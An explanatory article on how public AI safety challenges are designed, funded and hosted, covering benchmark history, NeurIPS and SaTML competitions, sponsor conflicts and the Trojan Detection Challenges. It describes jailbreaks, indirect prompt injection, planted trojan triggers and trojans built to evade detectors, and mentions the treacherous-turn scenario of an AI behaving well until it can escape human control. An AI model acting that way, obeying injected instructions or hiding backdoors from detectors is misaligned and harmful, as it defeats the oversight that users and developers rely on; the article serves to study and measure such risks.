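# Who designs, funds and hosts public challenges in AI safety

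## What is a shared challenge, and why do researchers follow one?

A shared challenge is a public task with a fixed scoring method that many teams attempt. Researchers in machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have done much of their work this way since the 1980s. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, adopted the practice later. Between 2017 and 2026, academic conferences, AI companies, philanthropic funders and governments all invited outsiders to attack AI models, defend them, find hidden faults in them or suggest better ways of testing them, usually offering money or a publication.

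In a shared challenge, the people who choose the task and those who pay for it decide what will count as doing well before anyone submits an entry.

### The common task method

Most of these challenges derive from the common task method, also called the common task framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists its parts as a public set of training examples, a group of enrolled competitors and a referee who scores their submissions.

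The organisers announce a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and publish a large collection of examples with the right answers attached. Every team trains its program on that collection. The organisers also have a second collection, the held-out test set, whose answers they keep secret. Each team sends in its program, or its program's answers to the test items. The referee, usually a piece of software, compares the program's answers with the hidden ones and calculates a single number, such as the share the program got wrong. That number goes on a public ranking called a leaderboard, and the teams revise their programs and try again.

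The hidden test matters because a program can get a perfect score on examples it has already seen by memorising them. Even when the answers are hidden, a team that submits two hundred times learns a little about them from each score. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dealt with this in a contest on recognising speakers by their voices. NIST split the test material in two and updated one leaderboard after every submission and the other only from time to time. Large language models have made the problem worse because they train on so much text that it may include the test questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this data contamination and notes that it inflates scores.

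### From speech recognition to ImageNet

According to the linguist Mark Liberman, the method grew out of a collapse in funding. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and judged its theories more impressive than its translations. Funding for the field then nearly disappeared. DARPA, the Pentagon's research funding agency, later stopped funding speech research too for about ten years.

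DARPA returned around 1986 with a different arrangement, in which several teams would work on the same problem with the same data, towards a measurable goal. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* mainly credits Fred Jelinek, who pursued the idea at IBM, and Charles Wayne, who promoted it at DARPA. The first of DARPA's benchmark speech tests took place in March 1987, according to documentation at the LDC, an archive of language data. DARPA provided the funding and often paid NIST to gather the data and run the contest. This arrangement answered Pierce's complaint because officials could understand the scores without having a view on linguistics.

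Shared challenges also reduced error rates, which tended to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they levelled off. Liberman (2015) opened *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* with a phone that correctly answered a spoken question about the French word for "dog", and offered the field's history as a lesson to other scientists.

The statistician David Donoho, who watched much of this happen, describes in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) how contestants fell into a tight loop of adjusting and resubmitting their programs, and found the leaderboard hard to stop watching. He admires the method's clarity but also calls it narrow. Earlier data challenges could reward someone for finding an interesting new way to look at a dataset, which no automatic score can do. Some DARPA contests also let teams keep their methods secret, so few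 people learned how the winners had won.

The ImageNet contest showed how strongly a leaderboard can influence a whole field. It ran yearly from 2010 to 2017 and asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the familiar setup of public training images, unlabelled test images and a scoring server. A program could offer five guesses per photograph, and the main score was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The best entry scored 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, and scored 16.4%, while the runner-up scored 26.2%.

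The following year 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The vast majority used the same kind of network as the Toronto team, and by 2014 almost everybody did. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers of these networks, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later said that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" the networks until the 2012 contest. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and to 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the organisers then retired the classification track because it had little left to measure.

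*Academic competitions* (2023) calls the contest a catalyst and a test bed for deep learning, which seems about right, since the organisers invented none of the winning methods. Donoho goes further and argues that other designs could have delivered the same jump in 2012, and that if one of them had been entered, the money and attention might have followed it instead. His claim can't be tested, but the entry lists show that researchers moved in large numbers to whichever method had just won.

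A challenge gives researchers free data, working tools and a ready-made comparison with everyone else. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) also lists international recognition for the winners and a bigger audience when the event is held alongside an established conference. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents* (2020) recommends shared tasks to funders as "a proven mechanism for creating and encouraging specific research directions". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the common task method as a remedy for unreliable results, but also warns about communities that care only about the score.

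### Five kinds of challenge

People use "challenge" for several arrangements that pay for quite different things.

| Kind | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Teams attempt one task before a deadline, and the organisers rank them | Beating the other entrants on the chosen score by the closing date |
| Benchmark | Anyone can run a fixed set of tasks at any time and publish the result | A better number than the last one published |
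| Bug bounty | A company pays outsiders who report flaws in its own product | A new flaw that the company agrees is a flaw |
| Prize for ideas | Judges read essays, proposals or papers and pick the best | Persuading the judges |
| Standing arena | A platform keeps models open to attack, with a running ranking of attackers | Breaking models often, and coming back to do it again |

One event can fit more than one of these types. ImageNet was a yearly competition and served as a benchmark between competitions. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, wants the events in its competition track to leave behind something reusable, and NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to look for safeguards against gaming the score. Gray Swan Arena, the largest platform for attacking AI models, is a standing arena that also hosts competitions with deadlines.

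### Seven roles, and what happens when one moves

Imagine a small contest to find out which of two chatbots, Alder and Birch, better resists requests for help with fraud. The designer, a university lab, writes the forbidden requests and the rules for winning. The host, a non-profit, runs the website where people submit their attempts. The sponsor, a foundation, puts up $100,000. The suppliers are the two companies that make Alder and Birch. The contestants, two hundred volunteers, attack the chatbots, and the judges, three retired fraud investigators, decide whether each reply really helped a fraudster. The university keeps the transcripts, so it owns the data.

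Each chatbot faces 1,000 attempts. The investigators count 60 successful attacks on Alder and 50 on Birch, and Birch wins.

Suppose the company that makes Alder now does the judging, with everything else unchanged, and counts a reply as a failure only if a fraudster could use it without further help. The rule is reasonable, but Alder tends to fail by giving partial answers, so 30 of its 60 failures no longer count. Birch's failures are more complete, so only 5 of its 50 are dropped. Alder now wins, with 30 failures to Birch's 45.

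No transcript has changed and nobody has lied. The company didn't need to favour its own product on purpose, since its staff would naturally find the half-answers less alarming. As designer, the company could also have chosen fraud as the topic because Alder was already good at refusing it. As owner of the data, it could have withheld the transcripts that someone else would need for a recount.

In practice, one organisation often holds several roles in a contest, sometimes for good reasons. A company may be the only one able to supply its model, and may also be the only one willing to pay for the contest. It therefore helps to identify who held each role before looking at who won.

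### The vocabulary of attack

Safety contests mostly involve red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a person's behalf) reads and obeys them. The victim is usually the user. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides an official vocabulary for such attacks.

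The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. This measure is more complicated than ImageNet's error rate.

### Why safety is harder to score than accuracy

Programs tested on ImageNet made mistakes often, so a large test set measured them well, but a language model might give a dangerous reply only once in a million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. At one failure per million, a billion requests would produce about a thousand failures, while a test of 520 prompts would almost certainly find none.

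Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how informative such a clean result is. Suppose a model is either risky, with a harm rate of *p* per prompt, or acceptable, with half that rate. The risky model gets through *n* independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the acceptable one with probability (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the factor by which a clean result should lower the odds that the model is risky.

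AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers often use, has *n* = 520 prompts. If *p* is 1%, a perfect score cuts the odds that the model is the risky one to about a fourteenth of what they were, which is strong evidence. If *p* is 0.1%, it only multiplies the odds by 0.77, and at one in 100,000 it barely changes them. Halving the odds takes roughly 1.4/*p* prompts, so a test limited to 100,000 prompts can't halve them for harms rarer than about one in 70,000. Kaur still considers benchmarks useful for common harms, but the harms people worry about most may well be the rare ones, for which a perfect score is very weak evidence.

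Safety challenges also involve an adversary. ImageNet's photographs stayed the same whichever program was tested, but an attacker sees what failed and tries something else, so the result depends partly on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because researchers in an earlier paper had given their own attack 392 responses per request and a rival attack only one. The reported success rates, 89% for their own attack and 31% for the rival, therefore couldn't show which attack was better.

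In the same paper, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised harmful requests to a model with a reputation for being hard to break. They counted a request as a success if any of 50 tries worked, and 83% of the requests succeeded. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of an attacker's apparent skill may come from the counting rule.

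The same thing makes claims about progress harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. Both can be true, because a single attempt can become less likely to succeed while attackers who get ten still succeed about half the time.

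A model can also do well because the test was weak. If nobody breaks it, it may be robust, or the contestants may have been beginners who would have failed against anything. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how well it separates good models from bad ones. If a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure to break a model cuts the odds that it is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A campaign that breaks 90% of both provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, despite its high success rate.

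Weak test questions can also make models look worse than they are. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that only one would clearly lead a model to break the developer's policy if the model complied.

Finally, a safety challenge needs a judge, either a person or an AI model, to read each reply and decide whether it is harmful, whereas ImageNet entries could be scored by comparing labels. The judge's error rates may differ between systems. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. If the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, the reported success rate is 46%. If the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the reported rate is 60%. The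 two systems are equally safe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but their reported rates differ by 14 percentage points.

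## How does a safety competition get onto the NeurIPS programme?

NeurIPS has run a competition track since 2017. Outside teams propose the contests, and the track's chairs accepted 18 of them for 2025 and 16 for 2026. A team that wants to run a safety contest has to persuade reviewers that the question is worth asking and that the scoring will answer it. The team also has to supply nearly everything the contest needs.

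### From proposal to programme

Competition proposals for NeurIPS 2026 were due by 15 May, and NeurIPS promised decisions by 15 June. Proposals could be at most eight pages long, excluding references and the organisers' biographies. The chairs asked for "a clear scientific question" and especially encouraged contests that help disadvantaged communities or evaluate language models and agents. They didn't list AI safety among their preferred subjects, though many safety contests could fit under the evaluation of language models.

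The review is single-blind, so reviewers know who the organisers are but the organisers don't know who is reviewing them. Chairs can reject an anonymous proposal, or one without biographies, before review. Naming the organisers makes sense for a contest, since a good idea is of little use if the team can't keep a scoring server running for four months. The drawback is that reviewers will probably see a famous laboratory as less risky than an unknown group with the same idea.

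NeurIPS tells reviewers in its guidelines to judge proposals "as infrastructure for advancing the field, not as research papers". They consider the scientific task, the data, the evaluation protocol, the logistics and the ethical risks. The evaluation protocol is likely to give a safety contest the most trouble. Reviewers check whether the organisers have defined success unambiguously and explained how human or AI judges will work. They also look for a credible baseline, which is a simple working method for entrants to beat. Each reviewer then rates the proposal from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), rates their own confidence from 1 to 5 and justifies the verdict.

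The track uses the conflict-of-interest rules in the main conference's handbook. At academic conferences, such rules normally keep people from judging the work of close colleagues and recent co-authors. They matter in a field this small. Two members of the team behind the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which NeurIPS accepted, wrote a 2026 paper with a Jes Frellsen, and one of the three track chairs for 2026 has the same name. If they are the same person, Frellsen would normally leave the decision on that challenge to the other chairs. NeurIPS hasn't published who handled which proposal.

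Sponsors raise a different kind of conflict of interest. Neither the call nor the reviewing criteria include a question about who is paying for a contest or whether the sponsor sells something the contest would advertise. A reviewer could still raise the matter under ethics or evaluation but is not required to.

Teams that prepare before applying also have an advantage, because NeurIPS recommends launching in June but announces its decisions in the middle of that month. When Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues submitted their proposal, they already had a website, a scoring page, sample data and two tested baselines, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026). AIMS, a Stanford laboratory that studies how to measure AI, started even earlier. It opened its contest in April, a month before the NeurIPS deadline, and planned to present the results at a workshop of a different conference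 (*The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open*, 2026). Its later notice, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, gives 20 November as the closing date for entries. NeurIPS had told organisers to finish by the end of October "at the absolute latest", so the chairs evidently don't enforce every date.

### What NeurIPS supplies

An accepted team gets a session at the conference, publicity, and advice on choosing a platform. The call offers no prize money or computing resources. Štefánik and colleagues asked for promotion and a suitably sized room, which they described as standard support.

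Organisers can get the software for free. Many use Codabench, an open platform that accepts entries and displays a leaderboard. Computing power is harder to get. The operators of CodaLab, Codabench's predecessor, offer a default queue for small jobs but expect organisers who run contestants' code to provide their own machines. Organisers who keep their test data secret usually have to run contestants' code, and if that code examines large language models, they need expensive processors. Someone therefore has to donate the processors, and a team without a donor will tend to propose a smaller contest.

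A publication may be the most valuable thing NeurIPS gives organisers. They can submit their analysis to the following year's Evaluations and Datasets track, where reviewers may reject it, or to a volume of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* reserved for NeurIPS competitions, which guarantees acceptance after a light review. With the second option, organisers can count on a publication before any entries arrive, even if the contest produces a dull or negative result.

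### The 2017 contest on adversarial attacks

The track's first safety-relevant contest came in its first year, when the conference was still called NIPS. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow, Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, designed it around adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object.

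Teams could enter three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, they wrote programs that altered images so that a classifier would give any wrong answer. In the targeted attack track, the programs had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer chosen by the organisers. Teams in the defence track wrote classifiers meant to identify the objects in altered images correctly. The rules capped how far an attack could change each pixel and how long a program could run.

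The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on images that the teams hadn't seen. Defences scored for each image they classified correctly, and attacks scored for each one a defence got wrong. A team's score depended on who else had entered, which had never been true of ImageNet. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks, and other researchers later broke the leading defences.

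Google employees designed the task, and the event was hosted by Kaggle, a company that runs data-science contests and that Google had bought a few months earlier. But the contestants were attacking one another's classifiers, so Google had less to lose than a company that invites strangers to attack its own chatbot.

### How many safety contests has NeurIPS accepted?

The table counts a competition as a safety competition if entrants mainly attack or defend an AI model or a safeguard around it, look for hidden or biased behaviour, or test whether people can predict, steer or explain what a model does. It excludes contests that only reward a model for performing a task well, even a consequential task such as choosing medicines. It also excludes privacy contests unless entrants attack or defend a model.

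| Year | Count | Competitions | Do entrants attack or defend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | Trojan Detection Challenge | Yes |
| 2023 | 1 | Trojan Detection Challenge, language-model edition | Yes |
| 2024 | 3 | Competition for LLM and Agent Safety; LLM Privacy Challenge; Erasing the Invisible | Yes, in all three |
| 2025 | 1 | Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection | No |
| 2026 | 3 | Steerability Challenge; Predictive AI Evaluation Competition; AIMO Interpretability Challenge | No, judging by what the organisers have published |

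A looser rule would add a few more competitions. In 2022, one contest had teams train Minecraft-playing agents from human feedback, a technique developers also use to make chatbots behave well. In 2023, another asked entrants to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. Counting them would bring the total to only two in each of those years.

All three contests of 2024 were adversarial. In the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, entrants tried to jailbreak models and to recover the triggers of trojans that the organisers planted. In the LLM Privacy Challenge, some teams tried to extract personal information from a model and others tried to stop them. Entrants in Erasing the Invisible tried to remove hidden watermarks from AI-generated images without spoiling the pictures. Its organisers later published through the reviewed datasets track of 2025, a harder route, according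 to a citation in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026).

The attack competitions stopped in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 18 competitions but listed only one, on face detection, under "Responsible AI and Security". The others covered subjects such as weather, cancer images, brain signals and Pokémon. NeurIPS (2026) dropped that heading and listed all three safety-relevant entries under "Foundation Models, Reasoning, and AI Evaluation". No entry had red teaming in its name.

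This fits the 2026 call, in which the chairs encouraged evaluation. But NeurIPS doesn't publish rejected proposals, so the chairs may have turned down several red-teaming contests or received none. A shortage of proposals seems at least as likely as rejection, because by 2025 anyone who wanted to run a contest attacking the newest commercial models could use a standing arena such as Gray Swan's without waiting for a yearly deadline.

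### Who runs and pays for the three contests of 2026

NeurIPS has announced only the title of the Steerability Challenge, with no task, organiser or sponsor, so the contest's place in the table is provisional. It is included because steerability usually means how far a user or developer can adjust a model's behaviour.

The AIMS laboratory runs the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, a 2026 paper by an entrant, cites the organisers' baseline code under the account name "sangttruong". That name points to S. Truong, lead author of a 2025 paper on using models to make evaluation cheaper. AIMS's contest page, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, mentions neither a cash prize nor a sponsor. Teams supply their own computing while developing their programs, and the best teams can present their work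 at the conference.

An entrant's program receives a description of an AI system and a test question, then estimates the probability that the system answered correctly. It also has access to a few of the system's results on other questions from the same benchmark. The organisers measure the program's error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Always guessing 0.5 scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

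They repeat the measurement after the program has seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results. If *B*ₙ is the Brier score after *n* results, the final score for each pairing of a system with a benchmark is

0.1*B*₀ + 0.2*B*₁ + 0.2*B*₃ + 0.2*B*₇ + 0.2*B*₁₅ + 0.1*B*₃₁.

AIMS gives the example of a program whose error falls from 0.22 with no results to 0.09 with 31, for a final score of 0.14. Forecasts made after three or fewer results carry half the weight, because the aim is to judge a system without testing it at length. That would help a hospital choose between AI systems. The link to safety is indirect, though, since a program that predicts when a model will answer correctly may be unable to predict when it will do something dangerous.

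AIMS owns the hidden data, grades the technical reports and reruns the code. Its rules also let the organisers and their close collaborators submit entries "for comparison", which suggests that they won't compete for places. A strong entry from the organisers can be informative, but outsiders have to trust that the people who built the test kept it from colleagues who entered.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge has a more complicated set of backers. Its core organisers work at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) and at universities and institutes in Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The contest concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which teams develop models that solve difficult competition problems.

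Štefánik and colleagues want to know whether a model that solves such a problem has reasoned reliably or taken a shortcut. They turn each problem into a template and generate new versions by changing the numbers. If a model solves the original but fails most of the altered versions, they label its success as not robust. Contestants see the problem, the model and the kind of alteration, and predict the label. The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases.

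In early trials on one model, a classifier based on the model's internal activity reached up to 58% accuracy (±7.5 percentage points), and one based on signals of the model's confidence reached up to 69% (±10 points). Guessing would get 50%, so the first result is hardly distinguishable from chance. The rules also let entrants use any statistics about a model's outputs, so someone could win an interpretability contest without learning much about the inside of a model.

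AIMO supplies the secret problems and the competing models, and its manager, Simon Frieder, sits on the advisory board. To its credit, AIMO is helping to run a contest that could show that its own best entries are brittle. The organisers have a reserve of unpublished Japanese olympiad problems in case AIMO withdraws.

The European Union partly funded the organisers' work and paid for some of the computing behind the data. Teams can apply for up to 128 Nvidia H200 processors through the contest's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, but the site doesn't identify who pays for them. In the proposal, Štefánik and colleagues offered up to 10,000 processor-hours, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent. They were also waiting for an industrial sponsor to confirm a $500 prize for the best method in each of two tracks.

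AIMO itself pays far more for models that solve the problems than the interpretability contest pays for finding out whether they solved them reliably. The trading firm XTX Markets provides AIMO's $10 million prize fund, which the Oxford Mathematical Institute announced. In 2025 a single progress prize was worth $262,000, according to XTX Markets. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) puts that year's awards at more than $2.5 million and the number of teams at over 4,000. Štefánik and colleagues expected 20 to 40 good entries for the interpretability contest, which couldn't exist without the models that AIMO's money attracted.

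### When sponsors join the organising team

Many roles can overlap in a proposal that passes review, as they did in the 2025 contest on AI face detection. Deepfake detectors, programs that try to recognise AI-generated faces, can be more accurate for some groups of people than for others. *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues, proposed the contest to find detectors whose accuracy differs less between groups.

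Shu Hu of Purdue University coordinated it. Hu's group built the training data, about 1.2 million generated faces and 400,000 real ones. Daniel Schiff, a co-organiser also at Purdue, supplied the test data from a collection of political deepfakes. The organisers used their own software to label the gender, age and skin tone of the faces in both sets. If that software misjudges some skin tones, the errors affect both the training and the final scores, and a detector could look fair partly because it was trained on the same errors.

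Hu's group had also developed the proposed baseline, which the proposal describes as the best available method. The choice mattered because a detector had to beat the baseline on accuracy before the organisers would rank it on fairness. The organisers seem to have changed their minds, since the contest's *Submission Requirements* page lists Xception, a standard image-recognition model, as the baseline instead.

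Two companies that sell detection tools sponsored the contest. Deep Media AI sells DeepID, which detects deepfakes, and Originality.AI sells web publishers a tool for checking whether content is original or AI-generated. In the proposal, Deep Media offered $900 in cash, and the two companies together offered $2,600 in credits for their own products. Every participant would also get ten free DeepID scans, and the organisers advertised free Originality.AI credits for students on the contest website, *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection* (2025). The organisers asked NeurIPS for a table in the competition room where the sponsors could demonstrate their products.

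The proposal lists three executives from these companies as organisers. Its list of roles describes Ryan Ofman, Deep Media's head of AI research, only as a sponsor, but Ofman's biography adds "evaluator". All three executives also co-wrote the results paper, *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

The sponsors would have had trouble changing the ranking, because a script on Codabench compared each entry with secret labels and the ten best teams had to publish their code. Randomly chosen members of the organising committee would vote only if entries tied on every measure, which Hu and colleagues considered extremely unlikely. The winner, the financial technology company Ant International (2025), reported beating 161 other teams. For $900 and some credits, the sponsors got a scientific audience for their products, a place on the organising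 team and authorship of the results. Nothing suggests that they misused their position. The proposal disclosed all these roles to the reviewers except the later authorship, and NeurIPS accepted it.

### The programme at SaTML

Adversarial contests can also run at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which began in 2023. Because the conference is devoted to security, attack contests there don't compete for places with contests on unrelated subjects. The early contests dealt with privacy, such as whether an attacker could tell if a particular record had been in a model's training data. In 2024 entrants could look for trojans planted in language models, use interpretability tools to find trojans in image classifiers, or play capture the flag. In 2025 Microsoft helped to run a contest on indirect prompt injection against an email assistant.

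In the capture-the-flag contest, as in the 2017 event, teams attacked one another. Defenders wrote instructions and filters to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret, and attackers then tried to extract it through conversation. The attackers broke every defence at least once. They could keep talking to a defence and learn from its replies, whereas the 2017 image attacks got no feedback from the defences they met in the final round.

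SaTML has a much smaller audience than NeurIPS, so its contests bring organisers less attention, but their results can still appear at NeurIPS. The team that ran SaTML's capture-the-flag contest published its data and findings in the main NeurIPS proceedings later in 2024.

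## What did the Trojan Detection Challenges set out to measure, and what came of them?

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023. Entrants looked for trojans in small image classifiers in the first edition and worked on language models in the second. The second edition also had a red-teaming track, which some of the organisers soon developed into HarmBench, a benchmark still in use in 2026.

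### The question behind the 2022 contest

The organisers asked on the contest's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" The US government's TrojAI programme had run detection contests since 2019, and the best detectors already did well against ordinary trojans. But theorists had recently shown that an attacker can plant a practically undetectable trojan in simple cases. Nobody knew whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in more realistic cases.

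The organisers worried that people who download trained networks from public libraries could get one with a dormant trojan, which ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. They also worried that future AI systems might behave well until they had enough power to escape human control, a scenario known as a treacherous turn. They considered trojans the closest thing to this that researchers could already study.

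Eleven people organised the contest, including Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

### Five tracks and 8,000 networks

Each test item was an entire neural network, rather than a photograph as in ImageNet. The organisers initially proposed a dataset of more than 6,000 networks, and *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) puts the final number at 8,000. The networks recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or objects in small photographs. A trojaned network gave one particular wrong answer when an image contained a trigger, which was either a small patch of pixels or a pattern spread over the whole image. The organisers trained the trojaned networks to stay similar to clean ones to make the trojans harder to spot.

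Most of the tracks used AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The baselines were three detectors from published research (Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS), except in the evasive track, where the organisers' own trojans were the baseline.

| Track | Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
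|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say which networks contain a trojan | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label prediction | Name the wrong answer that the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark the trigger's position and shape | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | Build 200 trojaned networks that fool detectors | AUROC (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
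| Final round | Detect trojans made with an entrant's evasive method | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The organisers tried to keep wealthy teams from buying an advantage. They banned entrants from training extra networks to learn from, and enforced the ban by trusting entrants and inspecting the winners' code. Student teams that couldn't otherwise take part could apply for $100 of computing credit. Each team could submit five times a day while developing its method but only five times in total on the final test set. According to the contest's *FAQ*, entrants also had to accept that the rules might change, because nobody had much experience of running such an event. The organisers updated the rules and part of the data a week after the contest opened.

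In all, 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions, but the individual tracks were fairly small. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 teams in the detection track and only five in the analysis track, which covered target labels and triggers.

### What the near-perfect scores meant

The winning detector, built by a team called Exness, was surprisingly simple. It calculated summary statistics for the parameters in each layer of a network and fed them to a basic statistical model. Planting a trojan evidently changed the parameters in a detectable way, even when the network behaved normally. Mazeika and colleagues called this good news for defenders.

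The gap between the winners and the baselines probably makes the winners look a little better than they were. The organisers had designed their trojans to be hard for existing detectors, and they had rewritten or adapted two of the three baselines themselves, as mmazeika and amsqr (2022) discussed on the contest's forum in *Trojan Detection Challenge*. Entrants to the detection track also had 1,000 labelled networks made the same way as the test networks, whereas someone who downloads a suspicious network has no such collection from the attacker.

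The final round dealt with part of this objection. The organisers used a method from the evasive track to make 1,000 new networks, half of them trojaned. They had announced that they would use the first-placed method, but they used the one from NJUST, the team listed second. According to the contest's *Tracks* page, entrants were to get no training data for this round and run their existing detectors unchanged. The round lasted from 1 to 4 November, and two teams scored 100%. If the organisers kept to their plan, those teams' detectors worked on a kind of trojan that they had not been trained on. However, the networks only recognised handwritten digits, which is about the easiest task in the field.

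The evasive track had a flaw in its scoring. The organisers scored each submission by the highest AUROC that any of three detectors achieved against it, and the lowest score won, so entrants had a reason to push detectors below 50%. But a detector with an AUROC of 30% is as useful as one with 70%, because its user can reverse its verdicts. The organisers hadn't foreseen this, but they reported that the winning trojans still beat the baselines after accounting for it, and that MNTD, which they trained on the submitted networks, did no better than chance.

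In November, new detectors caught the trojans that had fooled every existing detector in October. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan's success against known detectors is a poor predictor of its success against new ones, and their results support that. Entrants did much worse at trigger synthesis. Even the best team's predicted patches overlapped poorly with the real ones, so entrants could tell that a network had a trojan but not exactly what would activate it.

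### Who paid for it

The Trojan Detection Challenge had a $50,000 prize pool, and the largest award, $10,000, went to first place in the detection track (*Prizes*, 2022). First-place teams could also help write the results paper, and eight of its 19 authors were entrants.

The prize money had two apparent sources. In June 2022 the Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed a $50,000 grant for the contest's prizes. FTX collapsed in November, within days of the contest's end. The results paper credits Open Philanthropy for the prize fund, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists a February 2023 Open Philanthropy grant that covered prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. Open Philanthropy presumably replaced the Future Fund after the collapse. None of these funders had a model in the contest.

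In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) estimated whether such a contest is worth the money. It put the cost at about $65,000 and assumed that 2% of the research done by the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered would afterwards shift towards trojans. Under these assumptions, $1 million spent on such contests would buy the equivalent of 390 years of a typical researcher's work on a relevant safety topic. The same sum would buy 170 years if CAIS paid a talented scientist directly, 3,300 if it ran conference workshops and 29,000 if it hosted conference socials. CAIS described its assumptions as first-pass guesses and suggested that a later study compare what participants published before and after an event. Until someone makes that comparison, the ranking mostly reflects what CAIS staff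 and the researchers they consulted already believed.

### A thousand triggers in one language model

For 2023 the organisers moved from image classifiers to large language models. They offered a smaller and a larger model in each of two tracks, so that teams with little computing power could take part, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023).

The trojan track used Pythia, a family of open research models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, all innocent-looking sentences. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 harmful outputs, with ten triggers for each output. Entrants received the altered model, the original model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). They had to find the other 800 triggers.

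Teams received two scores. The first measured how often a proposed trigger made the model produce the right output. The second, called recall, measured how closely the proposed trigger resembled the sentence the organisers had planted. If the planted sentence was "The blue kettle sings on Tuesdays" and a team found that "grey harbour list" produced the same output, the team would get a perfect first score but almost zero for recall.

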